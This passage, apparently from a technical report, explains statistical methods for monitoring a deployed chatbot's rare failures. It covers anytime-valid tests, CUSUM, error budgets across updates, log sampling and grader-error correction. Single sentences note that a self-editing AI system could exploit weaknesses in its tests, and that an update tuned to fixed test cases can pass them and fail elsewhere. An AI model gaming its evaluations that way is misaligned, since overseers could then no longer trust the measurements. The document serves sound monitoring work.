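The score described so far can raise an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the failure rate is low. To show that, the developer reverses the test, with 3 in 10,000 as the hypothesis to refute and 1 in 10,000 as the alternative. Each clean case now multiplies the score by exp(0.0002), and each failure divides it by 3. When the score reaches 20, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

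With no failures, this takes ln 20/0.0002, or about 15,000 cases. The rule of three described earlier requires only 10,000 clean cases for the same claim, provided the developer sets that number in advance. The extra 5,000 cases allow the test to tolerate failures. Each failure adds about 5,500 clean cases to the requirement, so a developer who finds one failure can certify the rate after roughly 20,500 cases. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, certification takes about 33,000 cases on average.

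A bolder gambler could bet that the failure rate is zero. Each clean case then multiplies the score by about exp(0.0003), and the test needs only 10,000 clean cases, the same as the fixed sample. But a single failure reduces the score to zero permanently, because failures are impossible at a rate of zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. If the developer puts half the money on a rate of zero and half on 1 in 10,000, a clean run needs about 11,400 cases. With one failure, the half on 1 in 10,000 can still reach the threshold, at about 24,000 cases.

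A failure rate certified to be below 3 in 10,000 could still exceed the tolerable 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to take 1 in 10,000 as the hypothesis to refute and bet on a lower rate. Even with the boldest bet, this would take 30,000 clean cases.

### Confidence sequences

An interval for the failure rate would tell the developer more than a yes-or-no test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as an ordinary test: someone who recalculates it every day will sooner or later get one that misses the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with the guarantee

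P(the true rate is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

The developer can build one by running a bet against every possible rate m at once. If Kₙ(m) is the wealth from betting against m, the interval consists of all the rates that the bets have not yet refuted:

Cₙ = {m : Kₙ(m) < 1/α}.

By Ville's inequality, the wealth from betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped from the candidates.

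Constant checking requires a wider interval, as the earlier example of 4 failures in 50,000 conversations shows. Suppose the bettor spreads the money over all possible failure rates, with most of it on rates of around 1 in 10,000 or less. After those 50,000 conversations, the 95% confidence sequence runs from about 1.3 to 25 failures per 100,000 conversations. An exact interval for a single look runs from 2.2 to 20.5, so the confidence sequence is about 30% wider.

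Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed formulas that need few assumptions about the data. One of their simplest, rescaled for observations between 0 and 1, puts the true average within

±0.85 × √[(ln ln 2n + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/n]

of the observed one. They find that a more refined sequence stays less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes. But the simple formula allows for the most variable data possible, and rare failures vary very little. For 50,000 conversations it gives a margin of about 950 per 100,000, when the estimated failure rate is 8. Shrinking the margin to 10 per 100,000 would take about 500 million conversations.

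Rare failures therefore call for a sequence that adapts to how little the data vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas showed how to build one by betting in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared the two approaches in experiments that test explanations of how neural networks work, and the betting sequence needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to reach a conclusion. Asiaee limits the bet λ to between −1/2 and 1/2, a cautious range for rates near zero. With λ = 1/2 in the alarm example, each failure would yield a gain of only 50%, and the average wait would rise from 23,000 cases to about 42,000, before allowing for overshoot.

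### When the rate changes

The discussion so far has assumed a constant failure rate. If the rate drifts, confidence sequences remain valid, but they estimate the average of the rates up to each moment. Howard and colleagues define the target this way, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls it a "moving parameter". A running average can hide a late rise. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 over the first 200,000 graded cases and then triples, the average after another 20,000 cases is still only 1.2 in 10,000.

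Wald's score has the same problem. It falls steadily during those 200,000 acceptable cases, typically to about one 70-millionth, and has to regain all of that before it can reach 20. After the rate triples, the alarm would take more than 160,000 further cases, compared with 26,000 from a fresh start.

Change detection solves this by restarting the evidence. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

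Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1),

where Lₙ is the multiplier for the nth case, here 3 or exp(−0.0002). Whenever the score falls below 1, the next case starts again from 1. Good behaviour in the past no longer counts against an alarm.

A method that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the 5% lifetime guarantee no longer holds. The developer can still control the average number of cases between false alarms by choosing the threshold. The figures below show roughly how false alarms trade off against detection delay in the example. The delays assume that the score is at 1 when the rate jumps from 1 to 3 in 10,000.

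| CUSUM threshold | Average cases before a false alarm | Average delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 270,000 | 19,000 |
| 100 | 1.5 million | 31,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 million | 49,000 |

With 10,000 reviewed cases a day, a threshold of 20 means a false alarm about once a month and a delay of two days. A threshold of 1,000 means a false alarm about once in four years and a delay of five days. The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires only about 18,000 extra cases. The best choice depends on what an alarm triggers, since an unnecessary rollback is worse than an unnecessary second look. Reviewing fewer cases lengthens every delay proportionally. At 1,000 cases a day, detecting the rise would take about 19 days even with the lowest threshold.

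These figures require a known rate before the change and independent cases. Shin and colleagues built e-detectors for situations where developers know less. An e-detector adds up many e-processes, one started at each step, or takes the largest of them. If the alarm threshold is 1/α, the average wait before a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, whatever the distribution of the data before the change, as long as each e-process is valid. For example, with one-day steps and a threshold of 20, the average wait is at least 20 days. When the sum and the maximum use the same threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum because it never raises the alarm later.

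An e-detector applied to eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. Its threshold allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The method needed only a limit on the size of the points margins, not a model of how they vary.

A test can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% and still detect changes. Shin and colleagues do this by giving each restart less money than the one before, so that the starting amounts never add up to more than one unit. Later changes take longer to detect because the bet that starts when the change happens has less money, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time already passed.

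### Errors across many fixes

A developer who ships fixes regularly also accumulates error across updates. Suppose each update must pass a test at 95% confidence, and a bad update passes 5% of the time. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of G bad updates passes as 1 − (1 − η)^G, where η is each bad update's chance of passing. With η = 5%, this exceeds half after 14 bad updates. Making each test anytime-valid doesn't help, because every new version begins a new test with its own 5% chance of passing a bad update.

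Sun and colleagues respond with an error budget that covers all versions together. Leaving aside a small reserve in their scheme, the rth update may use

δᵣ = 6δ/(π²r²)

of a total budget δ. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares add up to δ however many updates follow. With a total of 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

In the certification example, the score must then reach 1/δᵣ instead of 20. The first update needs about 17,500 clean cases, the tenth 40,500 and the hundredth 63,500. The requirement grows slowly, but a team that ships an update every week may not have 40,000 reviewed cases for each one.

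Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI agents that analyse data, one deciding whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a product feature. In each of 20 runs, a language model proposed ten successive updates to each agent. The researchers aimed to keep wrong approvals at or below 5%. With no validation, the agents' error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the error budget, both rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have provided.

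In those experiments, the researchers could simulate as many fresh datasets as each test required, with the right answer known. A developer relying on live traffic has to wait for new conversations and pay graders to label them. The experiments also show why the data must be fresh, since an update tuned on a fixed set of test cases can reproduce all the correct answers there and fail everywhere else.

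Similar budgets appear in research on AI systems that modify themselves. *SGM* (2025) proposes one error budget for all of a system's edits and acknowledges the problem of "alpha-death", in which earlier tests use up the budget and leave too little for later ones. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive edit a smaller share of the budget and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It does not prove that the whole arrangement is safe when the system choosing the edits can exploit weaknesses in the tests.

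A budget that limits the chance of accepting even one bad update may be stricter than a developer needs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that such a budget can block good updates, and instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. This seems reasonable for minor faults that the developer can reverse. If one bad update could cause serious injury, the stricter budget is easier to defend, because it matters little that most of the other updates were sound.

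### What the guarantees assume

All of these tests assume that the developer knows how conversations entered the sample. Graders often look where they expect failures, which raises the observed failure rate. Asiaee shows how to correct for this when the sampling probabilities are known. The correction weights each observation by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. If half the sample is random and half comes from suspicious conversations, no weight exceeds 2, and the test stays valid even if the definition of "suspicious" changes as results arrive. The developer must choose each sampling rule before seeing the labels of the conversations it selects.

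The tests also assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the true failure rate is a tolerable 1 in 10,000, but the grader wrongly flags one sound conversation in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and the test raises the alarm after about 3,400 cases on average. The test has worked correctly, because the rate of flags is too high, but the developer may roll back a sound version. Missed failures delay the alarm. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the feared rate of 3 in 10,000 is measured as 2.4 in 10,000, and the average wait for an alarm doubles from 26,000 to about 53,000 cases.

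When a grader gives a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label, a high score doesn't by itself show how strong the evidence is. Cho and Sun address this problem in deciding when an AI coding system should release its answer. They collect wrong answers that scored well and measure how unusual a new score would be among them. The resulting evidence is valid only if the collected wrong answers are at least as hard to tell from correct answers as those that come up in use.

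Howard and colleagues don't require conversations to be independent, and neither does Ville's inequality. The next conversation only needs to have at most the tolerable chance of failing, given everything observed so far. Users who resend a failed request break this condition, because after one failure, another is far more likely than 1 in 10,000. Three failures in a row from one user multiply the score by 27, which is enough to raise an alarm from a starting score of 1.

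Reviewing a small random sample of a large log, in random order, largely removes this problem, because two conversations from the same user will rarely appear close together. The test then measures the failure rate in that log. If the log is small or a few users account for much of it, the developer can sample one conversation per user, but this measures the rate per user, not per conversation.

### The objection that these tests are slow

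Critics object that e-processes give up too much power, meaning the chance of detecting a real problem with a given amount of data. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 observations from a bell-shaped distribution. An ordinary test detects the effect 91% of the time. Wald's test detects it 79% of the time if the tester knows the effect's size in advance, but only 47% of the time if the tester must estimate it along the way. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample size to match an ordinary test.

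The loss of power is smaller in the failure-rate example. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the score has a 63% chance of reaching 20 within 26,000 cases. A one-off test on 26,000 cases, with six or more failures counted as significant, has a 79% chance of detecting the same rate. This is consistent with Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which concerns a test's average length, not its power by a deadline.

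Both papers reply that the loss comes from using a score designed to run forever. A developer who can name a maximum sample size N can start from the ordinary test at N and ask each day how likely it is to end in rejection, given the data so far and assuming that the tolerable rate is true:

φₙ = P(the test rejects at N | the first n cases).

Koning and van Meer prove that this running probability is itself an anytime-valid test and that it matches the ordinary test exactly at N. Holmes and Walker stop as soon as the probability passes a high threshold, such as 95%. In their examples, this method needs a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the ordinary test's for the same power, and it typically uses 20% to 25% fewer observations when there is a real effect.

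The one-off test on 26,000 cases rejects if there are at least six failures, and that count can't fall as more cases come in. The developer can therefore check daily and raise the alarm at the sixth failure, without waiting for the remaining cases. The chance of a false alarm stays at 4.9% and the power at 79%. At the feared rate, the sixth failure arrives after 20,000 cases on average.

The limitation is that the test must end at the 26,000th case. If the sixth failure hasn't come by then, the developer can't extend the test just because five looked suspicious. Koning and van Meer allow a change of plan before the deadline. With four failures after 13,000 cases, the running probability is 37%, and the developer may abandon the original test and start a new one, on new data, at a significance level of 37%. The overall false-alarm rate is still at most 4.9%.

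A test with a deadline works well in the weeks after a release, when the developer wants to know soon whether the fix has worked, but not for detecting a rise in failures that might come a year later. A developer could use the six-failure rule for the first 26,000 cases and run CUSUM alongside it for as long as the version stays in use, though CUSUM will occasionally raise false alarms of its own.

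## Sampling logs for review and correcting for grader error

Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of a large log, and a model that labels all of it makes mistakes. The tests described so far, however, assume that the developer knows how the conversations were sampled and that the labels are correct.

Suppose a service logs 1,000,000 conversations and 100 of them are failures, a true rate of 10 per 100,000. A filter that takes little compute, such as a keyword search or a small classifier, flags 10,000 conversations and catches 80 of the failures. The developer can pay for 10,000 careful reviews. For now, assume the reviewers make no mistakes.

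### Why complaints and flags give no rate

Complaints are free to collect, but nobody knows what share of failures leads to one, so five complaints could come from five failures or from five thousand. If complaints halve after a fix, failures may have halved, or users may have tired of complaining. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given rule. The paper gives several reasons for not relying on user reports: people under-report many harms, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

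Flagged cases alone don't give the failure rate either. In two-stage review, a cheap filter picks out suspicious conversations and a stronger grader checks them. If reviewers use all 10,000 reviews on flagged conversations, they find 80 failures, which are very useful to engineers who need examples to fix. But the failure rate among the reviewed conversations is 0.8%, which is 80 times the true rate. Dividing the 80 failures by all 1,000,000 conversations gives only a lower limit, because the filter may have missed an unknown number of failures.

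Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that if a model's score determines which cases humans check, the plain average of the human labels can settle on the wrong value, even with unlimited checks.

A before-and-after comparison of confirmed flags is safer, but only if the filter catches the same share of failures both times. A fix can easily change that share. If retraining removes crude failures the filter catches and leaves the subtle ones, confirmed flags might fall from 80 to 10 while total failures fall only from 100 to 30.

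### Splitting the reviews

The simplest design that gives a failure rate is uniform sampling, in which every conversation has the same chance of review. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A sample with exactly one failure is consistent with 3 to 557 failures in the whole log.

Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, estimates the number of failures in each from a random sample, and adds up the estimates. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations. They find about 40 failures among the flagged, which puts the flagged total at 80, give or take 17. They will probably find none among the unflagged, since that part of the log has only 20 failures in 990,000 conversations. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.06%, or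 594 failures. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged conversations.

The table compares ways of dividing the 10,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated total, whose true value is 100. The last column gives the rule-of-three limit when reviewers find no failures among the unflagged.

| Flagged reviewed | Unflagged reviewed | Failures found, on average | Standard error | Unflagged failures not ruled out |
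|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,670 | 8,330 | 14 | 53 | 357 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 64 | 594 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 80 | no estimate | no limit |

The top row divides reviews according to the groups' shares of the log, and it does no better than uniform sampling. Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error by assigning reviews to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Under this rule, five in six reviews here go to conversations that look fine, and reviewers find only a third as many failures as they would with an even split. A review team that judges its work by the number of failures found will therefore tend to choose a worse design.

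Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) argue in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* that developers usually can't apply Neyman's rule, because estimating each group's variability would itself take many labels. That matters less in this example, where an even split already gives most of the rule's benefit.

A poor filter makes a stratified estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), on the EU's law for online platforms, explains that there is no bias because a human makes the final decision on every sampled item. The paper also advises taking few samples from groups with very few violations. That is risky when failures are rare, because the group with the lowest rate is also by far the largest, and a tiny error in its estimated rate changes the estimated total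 by hundreds of failures.

A better filter doesn't lower the ceiling much either. Suppose a looser setting flagged 100,000 conversations and caught 98 of the 100 failures. If reviewers read 5,000 of the remaining 900,000 conversations and found no failures, the ceiling would still be 540. It depends mostly on how many unflagged conversations reviewers have read. To bring it down to 100 in the original example, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure.

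### Weighting by the chance of selection

Stratified sampling is a special case of a more general method. Give each conversation i its own probability πᵢ of review, then count each failure found as 1/πᵢ failures. With N conversations in the log, the estimated rate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the reviewed conversations and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the inverse-probability estimator, which survey statisticians also call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a failure with a 1% chance of review turns up in one sample out of a hundred and then counts a hundredfold.

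In the even split, a flagged conversation has a one-in-two chance of review and a weight of 2, while an unflagged one has a weight of 198. The 40 failures found among the flagged conversations count as 80. About nine times in ten, reviewers find no unflagged failures, and the estimate is close to 80. Otherwise they find at least one, and the estimate is 278 or more. The estimate averages 100 over many samples but is rarely near 100 in any single sample. Finding one unflagged failure can triple the estimate from one week to the next.

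Pinterest's system uses a continuous risk score instead of two groups. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε).

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample leans towards risky items. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, because weighting can't correct for conversations that could never have been sampled. The score is used only to select items, not to label them. In a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

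In their simulations, where about 0.5% of items were violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Violations made up a fifth of the sample at γ = 4, but a few items that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights and dominated every estimate. Making the score less accurate, to imitate a model going out of date, widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate unbiased.

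Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine strata with score-based selection inside each stratum. On a handwritten-digit test with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on other datasets, and on one of them score-based selection without strata did better. None of these datasets had an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the few failures that get a low score affect the estimate far more.

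### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Paying people to read 30,000 unflagged conversations is expensive. Pinterest now uses language models to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But a model grader also makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, its error rates can be higher than the failure rate it is measuring.

Let r be the true failure rate, c the grader's recall and s its specificity. The grader flags a share c of the failures and a share 1 − s of the sound conversations, so the measured rate is

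a = c × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model graders:

r = (a + s − 1)/(c + s − 1).

If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a grader with 80% recall and 99.99% specificity flags 8 real failures and 10 sound conversations in every 100,000, for a measured rate of 18 per 100,000. If a fix then halves the failures, the grader flags 4 real failures and the same 10 sound conversations, for a measured rate of 14. The measured rate therefore falls by only 22%, even with a grader this accurate. Applying the formula to the measured rates of 18 and 14 recovers the true rates of 10 and 5 per 100,000.

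When failures are rare, low specificity can distort the measured rate far more than low recall. Missing a fifth of failures lowers the measured rate by at most a fifth, but the relative error from false flags grows without limit as failures become rarer. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their grader's instructions to minimize false flags while keeping recall above a set minimum. They apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example it is more than half.

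Nobody knows the specificity exactly. Suppose humans check 10,000 sound conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged one. The best estimate of the specificity is 99.99%, but the 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.25 to 56 per 100,000. With those limits and a measured rate of 18 per 100,000, the formula implies that the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 22 per 100,000. This range already assumes that the developer knows the recall and the measured rate exactly, so grading another ten million conversations with the same model would not narrow it.

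Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, with n conversations graded by the model and humans checking m₁ failures and m₀ sound conversations, it is

Var(r) ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − r)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + r² × c(1 − c)/m₁]/(c + s − 1)².

When r is tiny, uncertainty about recall matters very little because the last term multiplies it by r², while the specificity term keeps its full weight. So most of the checking has to be done on conversations without a failure, which is how Pinterest sizes its validation samples.

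Lee and colleagues also examine when human labels alone work better than a model grader calibrated with them. For rare failures and a recall of 80%, their comparison implies that the grader helps only if its false-flag rate is below about half the true failure rate. The example grader's false-flag rate equals the failure rate, so it doesn't help. For a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the developer would need human labels on about 1.8 million random conversations to calibrate the grader, compared with 1 million without it. Seven model graders that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences between chatbot answers also failed to beat human labels alone, though a grader on an easier benchmark did.

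The corrected failure rate is sometimes zero even when there are failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, reports a batch in which the model grader flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the recall. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples to estimate a classifier's specificity at 96.8%, so it had to set the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases. With so few examples, the method can't distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of zero.

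Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested remedies on a medical image labelling platform. Positives stayed at 20% of the unlabelled stream, but labellers missed fewer of them when half of their feedback examples were positive and when they answered with probabilities instead of yes or no. Chatbot failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations are far rarer, so people reviewing chatbot logs probably need balanced feedback even more. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three human reviewers was measurably more accurate than one reviewer.

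### When the fix changes the grader's errors

Lee and colleagues show that a developer can reuse the grader's recall and specificity measured before a fix, even though the failure rate has changed, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. But a fix changes how the model writes, which can change those error rates.

Suppose the retrained chatbot fails half as often but now explains at length what it can't do in the background. The grader wrongly flags some of these explanations, so false flags rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 and the measured rate rises from 18 to 19. Correcting for grader error with the old error rates gives a failure rate that rises from 10 to about 11. The developer would wrongly conclude that the fix had made things slightly worse.

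Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and the better model's actual accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. When one model grader's scores were corrected using the same error rates for both models, the better model appeared to be 33 points behind (95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind). The grader was much worse at judging the better model's answers. Its recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for that model and 0.38 for the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

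Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each model, along with the difference between the two. A difference near zero is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in grader quality was within chance, yet the shared correction still made one model look clearly better. A developer judging a fix therefore needs to pay for human labels on conversations from both versions.

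### A model labels everything, people check a random part

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall and specificity separately. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set it out, a model labels every conversation, humans label a random part, and the average disagreement corrects the model's total:

estimated rate = (average model label over the whole log) + (average of human label minus model label over the checked part).

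In the example, the model grader flags 180 of the 1,000,000 conversations, 80 correctly and 100 incorrectly, for a rate of 18 per 100,000. In a random sample of 10,000, humans find an average of 1 failure and the model flags an average of 1.8. The difference is −8 per 100,000, and adding it to the model's rate gives a corrected rate of 10 per 100,000.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor model predictions don't bias this estimate, provided that the model wasn't trained on the labels used for the correction; they just don't make it more precise. The checked conversations must also come from the same traffic as the rest. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction goes wrong if the true rate differs between the two groups, so human labels from before the fix can't correct a measurement made after it.

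The precision gained from the model depends on how often its labels differ from the humans' labels. The example grader's labels differ 120 times in a million, with 20 missed failures and 100 false flags. These disagreements outnumber the 100 actual failures, so the standard error of the estimated total is 110, slightly worse than the 100 from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight here is about 0.44, which reduces the standard error to 80. The weighted estimate is essentially never less precise than one from human labels alone, but when failures are rare, reviewers checking a random sample still waste most of their effort on conversations that both they and the model pass.

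The developer can do better by choosing where to check. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the probability of a human check vary from case to case. The estimate becomes the average over all conversations of

Z = F + (A/π) × (Y − F),

where F is the model's label, Y the human's, π the probability of a check, and A is 1 if the check took place and 0 otherwise. With the same π for every conversation, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès advise checking most often where the model is least sure, and in one of their experiments this saved over 80% of the labels that standard methods would have needed.

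In the example, a sensible plan is for humans to check all 180 flagged conversations and a random 9,820 of the rest. They remove every false flag, so the count of failures among the flagged conversations is exact. The standard error drops to 45, the lowest of any design so far. But the uncertainty about unflagged failures is almost as large as before, because even if humans find none among the 9,820, up to about 305 could remain.

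*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that choosing checks by the model's confidence can make the estimate very noisy if the uncertainty scores are poor, because a few cases then have extreme probabilities of being checked. If a grader is confidently wrong about a failure and the developer checks such cases one time in 10,000, finding that failure adds 10,000 failures to the estimated total. Giving every conversation a minimum probability of being checked prevents this.

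### Checking the corrected rate every day

The developer can also use the corrected score Z to include a model grader in the anytime-valid tests of the previous section. Before a human sees a conversation, the developer sets the checking probability π from the model's label and past results, records it, and draws a random number to decide whether to check the conversation. Since A/π averages 1, Z equals the true failure rate on average, however biased the model is. The developer can therefore bet on Z as if it were a human label, using the earlier multiplier 1 + λ(Z − m), as long as λ is also fixed in advance and is small enough that the multiplier can't go negative. Ao and colleagues use such corrected scores to build confidence sequences that remain valid even when the human labels arrive late.

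Suppose humans check every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the others. Z is then 1 for a confirmed flag, 100 for a failure that the grader missed but the 1% sample caught, and 0 for everything else. To raise an alarm when the failure rate exceeds a tolerable 1 in 10,000, the developer can again use λ = 2, so that each confirmed flag triples the score. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000 and the grader catches 80% of failures, the alarm still takes roughly 50,000 conversations to go off, but humans read only about 500 of them.

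The developer gets no such saving when certifying a low rate. To show that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, the developer has to bet that Z will be low, but Z can be as high as 100, which limits λ to about −0.01. Even with no failures, the score takes about a million conversations to reach 20, and humans check 10,000 of them. The rule of three requires the same number of clean human reviews without a model. To show that a failure is rare, humans have to check conversations that the grader passed, because confirmed flags can only show that it is common.

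More elaborate methods adjust which conversations humans check as labels come in. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, make each conversation's chance of being checked proportional to how unpredictable its human label is, subject to a minimum probability. On human votes between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a confidence sequence 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. An interval that wide would be useless for failures at 1 in 10,000, so the saving may not be as large for failures that rare. Human checks would still have to continue, since *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that they can be phased out only in the ideal case of a perfect model grader.

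The documentation of GLIDE, a software library for such estimates, includes a simulation of monitoring for invented answers, a common failure. In GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a model grades 100 conversations a week for 50 weeks and humans check 20 of them. In one run, the true rate of invented answers stayed at 28%, below the alarm threshold of 30%. The anytime-valid monitor raised no false alarm, although its settings allowed a 30% chance of one. In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15, but the monitor didn't raise the alarm until week 38. GLIDE's *Monitors* suggests restricting the running average to recent batches to shorten such delays.

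### Frozen graders

All of these corrections can fail if the grader changes between the two measurements. Model providers update their models, and developers improve their grading instructions, often while they are working on the fix. Suppose a new grader has 90% recall and wrongly flags only 2 sound conversations in 100,000. The table shows the measured rates per 100,000 conversations when the fix halves the true failure rate from 10 to 5.

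| Conversations | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 18 | 11 |
| After the fix | 14 | 6.5 |

A developer who used the old grader before the fix and the new one afterwards would see a fall from 18 to 6.5, or 64%. If the fix had done nothing, the developer would still see a fall from 18 to 11, or 39%, and would probably conclude that the fix had worked.

Differences this large between graders are realistic. On one Pinterest policy, the recall of current language models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

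A change in the definition of failure has the same effect. The chatbot in the first section promised to keep working in the background. If the developer later decides that "I'll keep an eye on this" also counts as a false promise, the measured rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Human labels change with the definition, so correcting for the grader's errors doesn't remove the increase.

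The remedy is to grade both samples with the same frozen grader, meaning that its model version, instructions and definition are all fixed. If the developer wants to switch to a better grader, it should regrade the old sample too and compare within one column of the table. This requires keeping the old conversations and their selection probabilities, not just the old labels. Pinterest stores the sampled items, weights, labels and grader versions for every daily run. It keeps the model version fixed where the provider allows it, and relabels old samples when a policy changes.

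When an alarm goes off, Dobi and colleagues regrade the stored samples and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rate has really risen. They distrust sudden rises because, when violations are rare, grader errors mostly push the measured rate up.

Freezing the grader keeps its rules constant, but not its error rates. In the table, the old grader shows a fall of 22% and the new one a fall of 41%, but the true fall is 50%. A frozen grader can still misread the new version's style, as in Fiedler's biology example, so the developer also needs human checks from both periods under the same definition. If the service deletes its logs after a set time, some old conversations may be gone before people can check them. A developer that expects to ship a fix should therefore have people label a random sample of the old version's conversations before the release.

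## Experiments comparing monitoring methods

Nobody knows the true failure rate on live traffic, so when a monitor raises no alarm, a developer can't tell whether the system is sound or the monitor is slow to detect a problem. Researchers avoid this by raising the failure rate themselves, either by damaging a model or by giving it harder cases from a chosen moment on. They then record each monitor's false alarms, detection delay and number of labels used.

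The results are hard to compare directly because the monitors test different things. Some test whether a model's behaviour has changed at all, some test whether its failure rate has passed a limit, and some test whether a single conversation is going wrong.

### Detecting any change between two versions

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for companies that keep retraining a released model. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a program gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches of scores, then bets on which scores came from which version. If the old version scores b on a prompt and the new one scores b′, that prompt multiplies the running evidence score by

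(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network's output and ε is the difference the developer will tolerate. The alarm threshold is again 20, for a 5% limit on false alarms.

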